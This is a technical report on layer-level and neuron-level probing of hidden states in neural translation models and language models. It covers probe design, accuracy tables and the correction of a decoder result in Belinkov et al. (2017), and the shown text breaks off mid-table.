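# Layer-level and neuron-level analysis of hidden states in neural sentence encoders: Belinkov et al. (2017), Peters et al. (2018) and Dalvi et al. (2018)

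## Sentence encoders, hidden states and the three studies

Layer-level and neuron-level analysis are two ways of examining a neural network that processes language. In both, a researcher runs sentences through a network already trained on a task such as translation, records the numbers it computes along the way, and checks which of them carry information about grammar or meaning. Layer-level analysis considers all the numbers that one layer, or stage, of the network computes for a word together, while neuron-level analysis considers each number separately.

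A sentence encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns the words of a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) that depend on context. This report covers three studies of such encoders. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) compared the layers of translation systems. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) compared the layers of language models, which predict words from their neighbours. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked individual numbers within the vectors. Jo and Myaeng (2020) later cited all three in one sentence of *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, before turning to another component, the attention head.

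### One sentence through a two-layer LSTM

*Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) contains the sentence pair "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book". Suppose the encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with two layers and 500 numbers per vector, as in the 2017 translation study. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes the words in order and carries a summary forward from each word to the next.

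The network first looks up each word in a table and retrieves its learned vector of 500 numbers. These vectors are layer 0. They don't depend on the surrounding words, so "herself" has the same vector in both sentences.

Layer 1 then works from left to right. At "herself", the third word of the first sentence, it takes in two vectors: the layer-0 vector of "herself" and its own output for the previous word, "bought". It also maintains a memory vector, which it updates at every word. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the equations of this update. For word $t$ in layer $l$, call the two incoming vectors, joined end to end, $x$. The layer computes four new vectors from $x$:

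$$i = \mathrm{sigm}(W_i x), \quad f = \mathrm{sigm}(W_f x), \quad o = \mathrm{sigm}(W_o x), \quad g = \tanh(W_g x)$$

With these it updates the memory vector $c$ and then computes its output $h$:

$$c_t^l = i \odot g + f \odot c_{t-1}^l$$

$$h_t^l = \tanh(c_t^l) \odot o$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The function sigm maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Each $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, the same for every word but different for each layer. With 500-dimensional vectors, each of the four matrices turns the 1,000 numbers in $x$ into 500.

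Three of the four new vectors are gates. The forget gate $f$ controls how much of the old memory $c_{t-1}^l$ to keep, the input gate $i$ controls how much of the new content $g$ to add, and the output gate $o$ controls how much of the memory to output. Each gate acts on every dimension separately, so one dimension can hold its value across many words while another changes at each word. A single dimension could therefore plausibly come to track a single property of the text.

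The result $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of layer 1 for "herself". Layer 2 repeats the procedure with its own weights, taking the states of layer 1 as its input. For the whole sentence, the encoder produces a grid of five words by three layers (counting layer 0), which contains 15 vectors, or 7,500 numbers. A layer is one row of this grid. A neuron, as Dalvi and colleagues use the term, is one dimension of a hidden state, such as the 37th number in layer 2, tracked across the words of a sentence. Its value for a particular word is its activation, so this neuron has five activations in the example sentence.

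By layer 1 the two occurrences of "herself" have different hidden states. The state depends on "Sarah bought herself" in the first sentence and on "Sarah herself" in the second. Words to the right of "herself" don't affect either state. Many encoders therefore add a second LSTM that runs from right to left and join its states to those of the first. Dalvi and colleagues used a bidirectional translation encoder like this. It has two layers with 500 dimensions in each direction, which gives 2,000 neurons per word.

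### Translation models, language models and transformers

The information in an encoder's hidden states depends on the task it was trained on. In an encoder-decoder translation model, the encoder processes the source sentence and a second network, the decoder, produces the translation one word at a time. Before each output word, an attention mechanism computes a weight for every encoder state and gives the decoder the weighted average of the states. In the notation of *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019), attention maps the encoder states $\{h_1, \dots, h_N\}$, the previous decoder state $d_{i-1}$ and the previous output word $t_{i-1}$ to a context vector $c_i$. The decoder then predicts the next word $t_i$ from $c_i$, $d_{i-1}$ and $t_{i-1}$.

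Training uses pairs of sentences without grammatical labels. But a Spanish translation of the first example sentence needs the reflexive pronoun *se*, and the second needs the intensifier *misma*, so correcting translation errors during training pushes the encoder towards different states for the two uses of "herself". The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which scores output from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation.

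A bidirectional language model, or biLM, needs only plain text. One model predicts each next word from the words before it, a second predicts each previous word from the words after it, and training maximises the sum of their log probabilities:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left( \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k \mid t_{k+1}, \dots, t_N) \right)$$

At each layer, Peters and colleagues join a word's forward and backward states into one vector, with 512 dimensions from each direction. For "herself" in the first sentence, the forward half depends on "Sarah bought herself" and the backward half on "herself a book". The forward and backward models share their word vectors and output layer but have separate weights in between. At layer 0, a small network computes each word's vector from its letters, instead of using a lookup table like the one above. A suffix such as *-ed* can therefore affect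 the vector before any context comes in.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to the words that occurred, so a perplexity of 40 corresponds to choosing among 40 equally likely words. Peters and colleagues wanted to compare architectures that predict text about equally well. Their biLMs have perplexities of 37.5 for a four-layer LSTM, 39.7 for a two-layer LSTM, 40.7 for a six-layer transformer and 44.5 for a 16-layer gated convolutional network. Each layer of the convolutional network combines neighbouring words within a fixed window and controls the result with gates.

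The transformer does not use recurrence. Each of its layers contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every word, a head assigns weights to the words available to it and adds up their vectors using these weights. The resulting vector is the head output. The layer then combines the outputs of all its heads and passes them through a small feed-forward network to obtain the hidden state. The base version of BERT, a widely used transformer encoder from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its head outputs have 64 dimensions and its hidden states have 768, as Jo and Myaeng explain. In a transformer biLM, the forward model has to mask the words to the right, since otherwise it could copy the word it should predict.

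### What the labels look like

To test whether a hidden state carries linguistic information, a researcher needs words with known linguistic properties. The 2019 paper on translation models illustrates the three kinds of word label that matter most below with the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", which it tags in English and, for morphology, in German.

| English word | POS tag | Semantic tag | German word | Morphological tag |
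|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | NP | PER | Obama | nn.nom.sg.neut |
| receives | VBZ | ENS | empfängt | vvfin.3.sg.pres.ind |
| capital | NN | REL | Hauptstadt | nn.dat.sg.fem |
| USA | NP | GEO | USA | ne.gen.pl.* |

A part-of-speech (POS) tag gives the word class, such as NP for a proper noun, VBZ for a verb in the third person singular present, and NN for a common noun. A morphological tag adds every grammatical feature that the word's form expresses. The tag for *empfängt* marks a finite verb in the third person singular present indicative, and the tag for *Hauptstadt* marks a feminine noun in the dative singular. Languages with rich inflection have many morphological tags. The Arabic data in the 2017 study has 1,969 of them, compared with 42 POS tags.

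Semantic tags classify words by their meaning in context. The scheme has 66 tags in 13 broader groups; ENS, for example, marks an event in the simple present. Semantic tags often separate words that share a POS tag. Obama and USA are both proper nouns, but Obama is tagged as a person (PER) and USA as a geopolitical entity (GEO). "Every", "no" and "some" are all determiners in the usual POS scheme, but their semantic tags distinguish universal quantification, negation and existential quantification. The comma has several semantic tags, depending on whether it stands for "and", stands for "or" or introduces an apposition. Semantic tags are also a useful test of what context adds. "Herself" has the POS tag PRP in both sentences about Sarah, but its semantic tag is REF (reflexive) in the first and EMP (emphasising) in the second. No classifier could tell these two apart at layer 0, because their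 vectors are identical there.

### The shared question and the idea of a probe

All three studies examine which linguistic properties can be easily predicted from which parts of a network. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. The researcher trains the network on its own task, freezes its weights, runs labelled sentences through it and records each word's hidden state at one layer. The probe is then trained on these vectors and their labels, and its accuracy on new sentences is used to measure how accessible the property is in that layer. Researchers compare layers by repeating the procedure for each one.

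In their survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) note that the same technique is also called "diagnostic classifiers" and "auxiliary prediction tasks", among other names. Their main reservation about it is that a probe may extract information that the network never uses. The probe is a new model with its own training data, so a high score shows only that the information was present.

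### Earlier work

Researchers were examining the internal states of language networks long before these studies. Around 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences, grouped words by their hidden states and found that the groups resembled lexical categories. Belinkov et al. (2017) modeled their study directly on work by Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight (2016), who trained English-to-French and English-to-German translation systems and used logistic regression to predict syntactic properties from the encoder's states. Shi and his colleagues observed that the lower layer preserved more local features and the upper layer more global ones.

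In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to predict three properties of a sentence from a single vector representing it: its length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. With vectors from a 1,000-dimensional LSTM encoder, the classifier predicted word order correctly in 91% of cases. With a plain average of word vectors, which discards order, it was still correct in 70%, against 50% for guessing. This is probably because some words tend to precede others in English, so the classifier could do well without any record of the order in the particular sentence. The result was an early sign that probe scores need careful baselines.

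Other researchers had looked at single dimensions. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. By colouring text according to the values of individual memory cells, they found one whose value fell along the length of a line, others that switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one whose value grew with the indentation of the code. One cell tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over at most 100.

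In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a one-layer network with 4,096 units solely to predict the next byte in over 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they fitted a linear sentiment classifier to the units, one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's accuracy because it shows that the unit affects what the network produces. But sentiment matters throughout a product review, and it was an open question whether individual neurons would also represent nouns, tenses or determiners.

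### The three studies side by side

The 2017 and 2018 studies differ in what they take apart and in the labels they use.

| Study | Networks | Unit studied | Properties | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and colleagues (2017) | LSTM translation models with attention, two layers | Whole layers 0, 1 and 2 of the encoder; also decoder states | POS and morphological tags | Lower layers represent word structure better; higher layers may concentrate on meaning |
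| Peters and colleagues (2018) | biLMs: LSTM, transformer and gated convolutional network | Whole layers | POS tags, phrase structure, which noun a pronoun refers to | In every architecture, word form dominates layer 0, local syntax the lower layers and longer-range relations the upper ones |
| Dalvi and colleagues (2018) | LSTM translation models and LSTM language models | Single neurons | POS, morphological and semantic tags; position in the sentence | Some properties depend on a few neurons, others spread over many |

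Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and MIT wrote both Belinkov et al. (2017) and Dalvi et al. (2018). All five who worked on the first paper also worked on the second, with one other colleague. Peters and colleagues worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, and took the idea of linear probes from Belinkov et al. (2017).

The citations for these studies can be confusing. "Peters et al. (2018)" can also mean *Deep contextualized word representations*, the paper that introduced ELMo, a method of feeding a weighted average of biLM layers into other systems. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* is the later analysis and reuses the ELMo paper's two-layer LSTM as one of its four models. Dalvi and colleagues posted their paper in December 2018 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2019, so it may be cited with either year.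 The 2017 translation paper exists in two versions because Belinkov and colleagues revised the decoder results after publishing it at the ACL conference.

The term "sentence encoder" can also mislead, because the three studies mostly examine the state of each word. Adi and colleagues, and later Jo and Myaeng, did study one vector per sentence. Peters and colleagues also build vectors for phrases, but they compute these from the states of a phrase's first and last words. A result such as "layer 1 is best for POS tags" is therefore about how well the vector at "herself" reveals that word's class in context, not how well any one vector represents the sentence about Sarah and her book.

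## Training a classifier on frozen hidden states

Belinkov et al. (2017) used probes to measure how much translation models learn about word structure. They trained the translation models on TED talks, with about 200,000 sentence pairs for Arabic, German and French and 100,000 for Czech. They froze each model, recorded a 500-dimensional hidden state for every tagged word, and trained a new probe for each layer or model they compared. Unless otherwise noted, the results in this section come from the top encoder layer.

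### Inside the probe

Take the Arabic word *al-kitāb* ("the book"). Arabic writes the article and the noun together, so the word's POS tag is DT+NN, a noun with a determiner attached. Call its hidden state $h$. The probe has one hidden layer of its own, with 500 units, and an output layer with one unit per tag:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_1 h + b_1), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2 z + b_2)$$

The maximum applies to each entry separately and replaces negative values with zero. The softmax function turns the output scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For *al-kitāb*, training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce $-\log p_{\text{DT+NN}}$, which is small when the probe gives the correct tag a high probability. At test time, the probe predicts the tag with the highest probability.

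With the 42 POS tags of the Arabic data, the probe's first layer has 500 × 500 weights and 500 biases (250,500 parameters), and its second has 500 × 42 weights and 42 biases (21,042 parameters), for a total of 271,542. With the 1,969 Arabic morphological tags, the total rises to about 1.24 million, more than twice the number of hand-tagged words available for training the probe (half a million).

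To limit overfitting, dropout sets a random half of the 500 hidden units to zero at each training step, so the probe can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Training also stops when the loss on held-out data has not improved for five passes. The Adam optimiser updates the weights after every batch of 16 examples, using its standard learning rate of 0.001.

### Choices that affect the score

The probe receives only one word's hidden state at a time. Belinkov's doctoral thesis, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning* (2018), explains why. An LSTM running over all the encoder's states would probably tag words more accurately, but it could extract information about context from the neighbouring states. When the probe receives a single state, any information about context must come from the translation model.

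A second choice is whether the probe should have a hidden layer. A linear probe computes each tag's score as a weighted sum of the 500 numbers, so it finds only information that such a sum can pick out. For example, if two neurons had the same sign for nouns and opposite signs for verbs, a probe with a hidden layer could use this pattern but a linear probe could not. In 2017 Belinkov and colleagues used a non-linear probe, reasoning that it should be able to extract useful information from good states. They also tried a linear probe, which gave lower scores but similar trends. For their 2019 journal paper, Belinkov and colleagues switched to a linear probe because they wanted to assess the states rather than get the best tagging scores. They noted that the ranking of different states usually stays the same with either kind of probe.

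Some corpora, such as the Arabic Treebank and the German Tiger corpus, have tags assigned by human annotators, called gold tags. The TED talks had no gold tags, so Belinkov and colleagues ran automatic taggers on them. A probe trained and tested on automatic tags is scored on how well it agrees with the tagger, including the tagger's mistakes.

For the Arabic-to-English encoder, POS accuracy was 89.6% on automatic tags and 80.3% on gold tags. The text differs as well as the labels, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone. Belinkov attributes the low gold scores to the change of corpus, which introduces many words unknown to the translation model. A word-based model gives every unknown word the same input vector, so the probe has to tag these words from context alone.

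A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Probes reached 75.7% on the Czech encoder's states and 94.6% on the French encoder's, but the Czech tagger uses 368 tags and the French one 33, so the scores can't show which encoder learned more. A useful comparison changes one thing about the translation model and keeps the tagged sentences, the tag set and the probe the same. The size of the states should also stay fixed where possible, since a longer vector gives the probe more weights to fit.

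### Words as units and words as letters

One such comparison is between word-based and character-based encoder input. The word-based models look up a separate vector for each word, so *kitāb* and *al-kitāb* start out no more related than any other two words. The character-based models compute each word's vector from its spelling, using a convolutional network that slides a six-character window along the word and checks for 1,000 learned patterns. Both models use the same kind of LSTM layers above the word vectors.

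The table gives the probe's POS accuracy and the translation system's BLEU score. Each cell has the word-based result first and the character-based result second.

| System | Gold tags (%) | Automatic tags (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 80.3 / 93.7 | 89.6 / 95.4 | 24.7 / 28.4 |
| Arabic to Hebrew | 78.2 / 92.5 | 88.3 / 94.7 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| German to English | 87.7 / 94.6 | 93.5 / 94.6 | 29.6 / 30.4 |
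| French to English | – | 94.6 / 95.6 | 37.8 / 38.8 |
| Czech to English | – | 75.7 / 79.1 | 23.2 / 25.4 |

Character-based input made the classifier more accurate in every case, and it also improved the translations. On gold tags, accuracy for the Arabic-to-English model comes close to the 95.1% that Belinkov and colleagues quote for a dedicated Arabic tagger. The gain in accuracy depends heavily on how many words are new to the model. For German, it is 6.9 points on gold tags but only 1.1 points on automatic tags, which cover the same kind of text as the translation data.

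A breakdown by word frequency supports this explanation. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew system, character-based input raised POS accuracy on gold tags by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words absent from the training data. For full morphological tags, the gains were 14.5 and 32.7 points. The advantage shrank steadily as words became more frequent. A model trained on many examples of a word can learn how it is used without using its letters.

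The errors are consistent with how Arabic is spelled. Probes on word-based states often mistook nouns with the article for nouns without it. This hardly happened with character-based states, because the article is always the prefix *al-*. Accuracy also improved a lot on plural nouns, which Arabic usually marks with a few regular suffixes. It improved little on conjunctions and certain particles, which are small classes of common words that a word-based model can memorise.

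### The target language

An encoder never produces the target language, but translation errors still shape its weights, so a target language with rich morphology might teach it more about the morphology of the source. To test this, Belinkov and colleagues trained systems from Arabic into English, German and Hebrew. They used only Arabic sentences that had translations into all three languages, so the encoders saw identical input. A fourth system was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the Arabic sentence it receives.

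The supplement to the 2019 journal paper by Belinkov and colleagues lists the figures for the word-based models:

| Target | POS accuracy (%) | Morphological accuracy (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.2 | 67.2 | 23.8 |
| German | 78.9 | 65.9 | 11.5 |
| Hebrew | 78.1 | 64.9 | 9.5 |
| Arabic (autoencoder) | 67.2 | 55.6 | 80.4 |

The order is the opposite of what was expected. English has the poorest morphology of the three foreign languages and gave the best Arabic states, while Hebrew, whose morphology resembles Arabic's, gave the worst. This may be because translation into English is easier, so the English system learned its task better. The BLEU scores suggest this, although they are not strictly comparable across target languages, because a language with many word forms gives a system more ways to differ from the reference translation.

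The effect is also small. Translating into English gives POS tagging results about two points higher than translating into Hebrew with word-based input, and only one point higher with character-based input. Belinkov and colleagues found the same pattern with German and Czech as source languages, where translating into English gave slightly better states than translating into Arabic. They also mention a similar experiment by Arianna Bisazza and Clara Tump (2018) on finer-grained tags, which found contrasting results.

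The autoencoder copies Arabic sentences very accurately, yet a probe trained on its states scores 13 points lower on POS tags than one trained on the English system's states. This is probably because copying only requires the network to preserve which word it saw, so it doesn't need to place *kitāb* near other nouns or separate a word's uses in different contexts. A high score on the training task therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will find linguistic information in the states.

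In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, a follow-up to this study, Belinkov and colleagues repeated the comparison with English as the source language, a four-layer encoder and United Nations documents, which exist in six languages. They trained one set of systems on 200,000 sentences, about as many as in the earlier study, and another on 2 million. The table shows the accuracy (%) of probes on the top layer.

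| Tags and training data | Arabic | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | English (autoencoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS, 200,000 sentences | 88.7 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 85.2 |
| POS, 2 million | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Semantic, 200,000 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 80.7 |
| Semantic, 2 million | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |

With ten times more data, the range of POS scores across Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian fell from 1.4 points to 0.5. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that the effect of the target language shrinks as training data increases. With Chinese included, the range fell only from 2.6 points to 2.0, so the conclusion holds better for the other four languages.

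The autoencoder trained on more data reached 96.6 BLEU, close to perfect copying, but fell further behind the translation systems in POS accuracy. Its top layer scored 86.9%, slightly below the 87.4% of its own layer 0, so the four layers added context but made a word's class slightly harder to predict. In the 2019 paper, Belinkov and colleagues found a similar deficit for grammatical relations between words, with about 80% accuracy for an autoencoder and 88% for translation models. The choice between translating and copying affects accuracy far more than the choice of target language.

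### The decoder result and its correction

Belinkov et al. (2017) also probed the decoder, but the ACL version of their paper contains a serious error in that analysis. The error shows how a probing experiment can be wrong even when all its numbers look plausible.

The procedure for the decoder is similar to the one for the encoder. Suppose that a system translates "Sarah bought herself a book" into Spanish as "Sarah se compró un libro". The researchers give the decoder the correct Spanish words one at a time, even if it would have produced different ones. After receiving *compró* ("bought"), the decoder computes a state, which it uses to predict the next word, *un* ("a"). The probe should predict from this state that *compró* is a verb.

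For Arabic, Belinkov and colleagues compared encoder states from an Arabic-to-English system with decoder states from an English-to-Arabic one. They also trained both systems without attention. The ACL version and the later revised version give these POS accuracies:

| States | ACL version (%) | Revised version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, with attention | 89.62 | 89.62 |
| Encoder, without attention | 74.10 | 74.10 |
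| Decoder, with attention | 43.93 | 86.71 |
| Decoder, without attention | 50.38 | 85.54 |
| Decoder, with attention and character-based input | 44.54 | 91.11 |

From the first set of figures, Belinkov and colleagues concluded that the decoder learns "impoverished representations" with little information about morphology. They argued that attention was the cause, because a decoder that can always access the source sentence has less need to build good states for its own words. The rise from 43.93% to 50.38% without attention seemed to confirm this.

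The revised version withdraws the conclusion. The decoder's states are only about three points worse than the encoder's, and removing attention makes them slightly worse instead of better. Attention still matters a great deal for the encoder, whose figures did not change. The BLEU scores did not change either, which suggests that the translation models were the same and the error came from extracting or labelling the decoder states.

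#### A check that would have raised suspicion

The decoder had just received the correct word. Since most words have the same tag in most contexts, a state that preserved the word's identity should have allowed the probe to predict the tag most of the time, even if the decoder had learned nothing about grammar.

The appendix of the ACL paper reports the results of this check. A classifier trained on word vectors from layer 0 of the encoder, which contain no context, predicted POS tags with 91.1% accuracy for German and 76.3% for Czech. With decoder states, accuracy was 53.6% and 36.3%. Taken at face value, these results mean that the decoder received a German word as input and then lost most of the information about its part of speech.

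Belinkov and colleagues noted that the decoder's 44% accuracy was above the 20% obtained by giving every word the most common tag, and inferred that the decoder was "still learning something about the target language". That accuracy looks low but believable against this baseline, whereas it looks like the result of a bug against the much stronger baseline of word identity.

#### The probable cause

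No later account of the decoder experiment explains what went wrong. The decoder section of the revised paper and the corresponding section of Belinkov's thesis present the new figures without comment. In the 2019 journal paper, Belinkov and colleagues compare encoder and decoder states again but do not discuss the earlier error there.

The numbers themselves point to an answer. The appendix of the revised version adds an experiment in which the probe predicts the tag of the next word from the current decoder state. Its results match the original figures for the current word:

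| Tagged language (system) | Current word, ACL version (%) | Current word, revised (%) | Next word, revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (from English) | 43.9 | 86.7 | 43.9 |
| German (from English) | 53.6 | 94.3 | 53.6 |
| Czech (from English) | 36.3 | 71.9 | 36.3 |
| English (from German) | 53.3 | 93.3 | 53.3 |
| English (from French) | 54.1 | 94.4 | 54.1 |

Five matches to one decimal place are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The original experiment almost certainly paired each state with the tag of the following word. After *compró*, the probe had to predict "determiner", the tag of *un*, when the researchers believed it was predicting the verb's tag.

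A shift by one word would also explain the misleading attention result. Without attention, the decoder state has to carry more of the information needed to choose the next word, so it would also predict that word's tag better. The original comparison probably found a real difference but attributed it to the wrong word.

#### What followed from the error

Several of the same researchers built a second paper on the uncorrected result. In *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why the decoder learned so little morphology. Their talk slides present the gap between encoder and decoder as the motivation for the work. For German morphological tags, they report 89.5% for the encoder and 44.55% for the decoder. Their Czech decoder figure, 36.35%, matches the faulty one in the ACL paper.

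Dalvi and colleagues nearly found the problem when they noted that the decoder computes its state to predict the next word, so the state might contain information about that word instead of the current one. To test this, they moved the labels one word forward. Accuracy dropped by almost 15%, and they kept their original interpretation. If their labels were already one word ahead, the test compared each state with the tag of the word after next, so a drop would be expected. Moving the labels one word back would have exposed the error.

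For each target word, Dalvi and colleagues then joined the decoder state to the encoder state that received the most attention, which raised German accuracy from 44.55% to 60.34%. The encoder state alone gave 43.43%. They took this as evidence that the encoder and attention supply morphological information that the decoder lacks. The shifted labels allow a simpler reading, in which the decoder attends to a source word to predict the next target word, so that source word is a good clue to the next word's tag.

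The second half of the paper tries to teach the decoder morphology directly. In the most successful method, the decoder has two output layers, one for the next word and one for its tag. Training maximises a weighted sum of the log probabilities of the correct words $t$ and the correct tags $m$, given the source sentence $s$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\log P(t \mid s) + \lambda\,\log P(m \mid s)$$

A weight of $\lambda = 0.2$ gave the best translations, with a gain of 0.6 BLEU for English to German and about 0.2 for the other two language pairs. The correction does not affect this modest improvement, because BLEU does not depend on the probe, but it does invalidate the original reason for expecting one. In the thesis, Belinkov presents the same experiments with a new rationale, which is that the decoder already learns a fair amount of morphology and might benefit from more.

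Later measurements agree with the corrected figures. In the 2019 paper, Belinkov and colleagues trained new systems between English and German, Czech and Russian, and in several cases probes did better on the decoder's states than on the encoder's. The decoder was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it processes words in only one direction, so its probe received half as many numbers per layer as the bidirectional encoder's.

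In 2019, Gongbo Tang, Rico Sennrich and Joakim Nivre used a classifier to test whether hidden states reveal the intended sense of an ambiguous noun. In their German-to-English transformer, the classifier seemed less accurate on decoder states (91.2%) than on encoder states (97.2%). *Erratum to Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* reports a bug in the code that generated the decoder states and corrects the decoder figure to 98.3%, which is higher than the encoder's. It lists each passage and number affected, so readers can see that the main conclusion, that the encoder does most of the disambiguation, still stands.

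## Comparing layers

Researchers compare the layers of a network by training one probe per layer and keeping everything else fixed. A difference in accuracy between the probes then reflects a difference between the hidden states, apart from chance variation in training.

### Three summaries of the same scores

The result is one score per layer. For example, Belinkov and colleagues predicted semantic tags from the English encoder of their four-layer English-to-Arabic system. Accuracy was 81.9% at layer 0 and 87.9%, 87.4%, 87.8% and 88.3% at layers 1 to 4.

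The simplest summary is the best layer, the one from which the tags are easiest to predict, which here is layer 4. Another is the gain over the layer below, which shows where the tags became easier to predict. The gain is 6.0 points at layer 1, −0.5 at layer 2, 0.4 at layer 3 and 0.5 at layer 4, so almost all the improvement over the word vectors happens at layer 1. Both summaries are correct, but much of the later dispute about layers depends on the difference between them.

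A third summary uses learned layer weights, which come from ELMo. Instead of training one classifier per layer, the researcher trains a single model on a weighted average of all the layers. For word $k$ in a network with $L$ layers above the word vectors, the average is

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the word's hidden state at layer $j$, and $\gamma$ rescales the whole vector. The weights $s_j$ come from a softmax, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the model, so a layer that helps with the task should receive a larger weight.

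The weights are harder to interpret than accuracies. If two neighbouring layers contain nearly the same information, training can divide the weight between them in many ways without affecting the result. A layer whose vectors have large norms can also contribute a lot to the average even if its weight is small.

### Word structure and meaning in translation encoders

Belinkov et al. (2017) compared layers 0, 1 and 2 of their translation encoders. The table gives accuracy on automatic tags for systems that translate into English. Each cell has the word-based result first and the character-based second.

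| Source language and tags | Layer 0 (%) | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German POS | 91.1 / 92.0 | 93.6 / 95.2 | 93.5 / 94.6 |
| French POS | 92.1 / 92.9 | 95.1 / 95.9 | 94.6 / 95.6 |
| Czech POS | 76.3 / 78.3 | 77.0 / 79.1 | 75.7 / 80.6 |
| German morphology | 87.6 / 88.8 | 89.5 / 91.2 | 88.7 / 90.5 |

Layer 1 scores higher than layer 0 in every case, since it adds context. It also scores higher than layer 2 in every case except the character-based Czech system, and that exception is probably a misprint. The same paper's main results give 79.1% for the top layer of this system, but the appendix lists that figure under layer 1, so the two Czech figures seem to have been swapped. Layer 1 also scores highest in the Arabic results, for both POS and morphological tags.

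The second layer nevertheless improves translation. Two-layer Arabic-to-Hebrew systems scored higher than one-layer systems, by 1.11 BLEU with word-based input and 0.56 with character-based input. Belinkov and colleagues inferred that lower layers focus on word structure and higher layers on word meaning.

The evidence supports only the first half of this. The BLEU gain shows that a second layer helps translation, but the study had no labels for meaning, so it could not show what that layer contributes. The losses at layer 2 are also mostly below one point, so it retains nearly all the word structure that a probe can find in layer 1.

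#### Adding semantic tags and two more layers

The follow-up study by Belinkov and colleagues tested the second half with semantic tags and its four-layer English encoders. These are the accuracies for three of the five target languages:

| Layer | POS: Arabic | POS: Spanish | POS: Chinese | Semantic: Arabic | Semantic: Spanish | Semantic: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
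| 1 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.2 |
| 3 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| 4 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

POS accuracy peaks at layer 1 for Arabic, Chinese and Russian, but at layer 4 for Spanish and French. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that English word classes are more useful in the upper layers for Spanish and French because these languages are closer to English. Most of the scores are close to the 91.95% accuracy of a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

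Semantic tagging accuracy rises from layer 1 to layer 4 by 0.9 points for Spanish, 0.6 for French, 0.4 for Arabic and 0.2 for Russian, and not at all for Chinese. All the gains are statistically significant, but the test set has 265,500 words, so a gain of 0.2 points means about 530 more words tagged correctly. Accuracy also dips at layer 2 in every system, so it doesn't rise steadily with depth.

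The upper layers shift slightly towards meaning. In all five systems, semantic tags gain more from these layers than POS tags do, a more consistent pattern than the peaks for either kind of tag. The difference is 1.0 point for Chinese, where POS accuracy falls and semantic accuracy stays level, and between 0.2 and 0.7 points for the other four.

From layer 1 to layer 4, accuracy improved most on semantic tags for discourse relations. In "he was not eligible to run because he holds U.S. citizenship", the probe on layer 4 correctly tagged "because" as introducing a subordinate clause, while the probe on layer 1 assigned a tag normally used for prepositions. The layer 4 probe also did better on events, tense, quantifiers and comparatives. It did worse on modal words such as "must" and "might", probably because they form a small class that a probe can memorise from word identity. Names of people,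 places and organisations showed no significant gain, although telling them apart clearly depends on meaning.

Errors in the labels may hide part of layer 4's advantage. Belinkov and colleagues looked at the first three cases in which "and" was labeled as joining words or short phrases, and layer 1 gave that tag but layer 4 did not. In two of them, "and" actually joined clauses or sentences, so the label was wrong and layer 4 was right.

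#### Depth or context?

The follow-up study also varied the encoder, with results averaged over the five target languages:

| Encoder | POS at layer 1 | POS at top layer | Semantic at layer 1 | Semantic at top layer |
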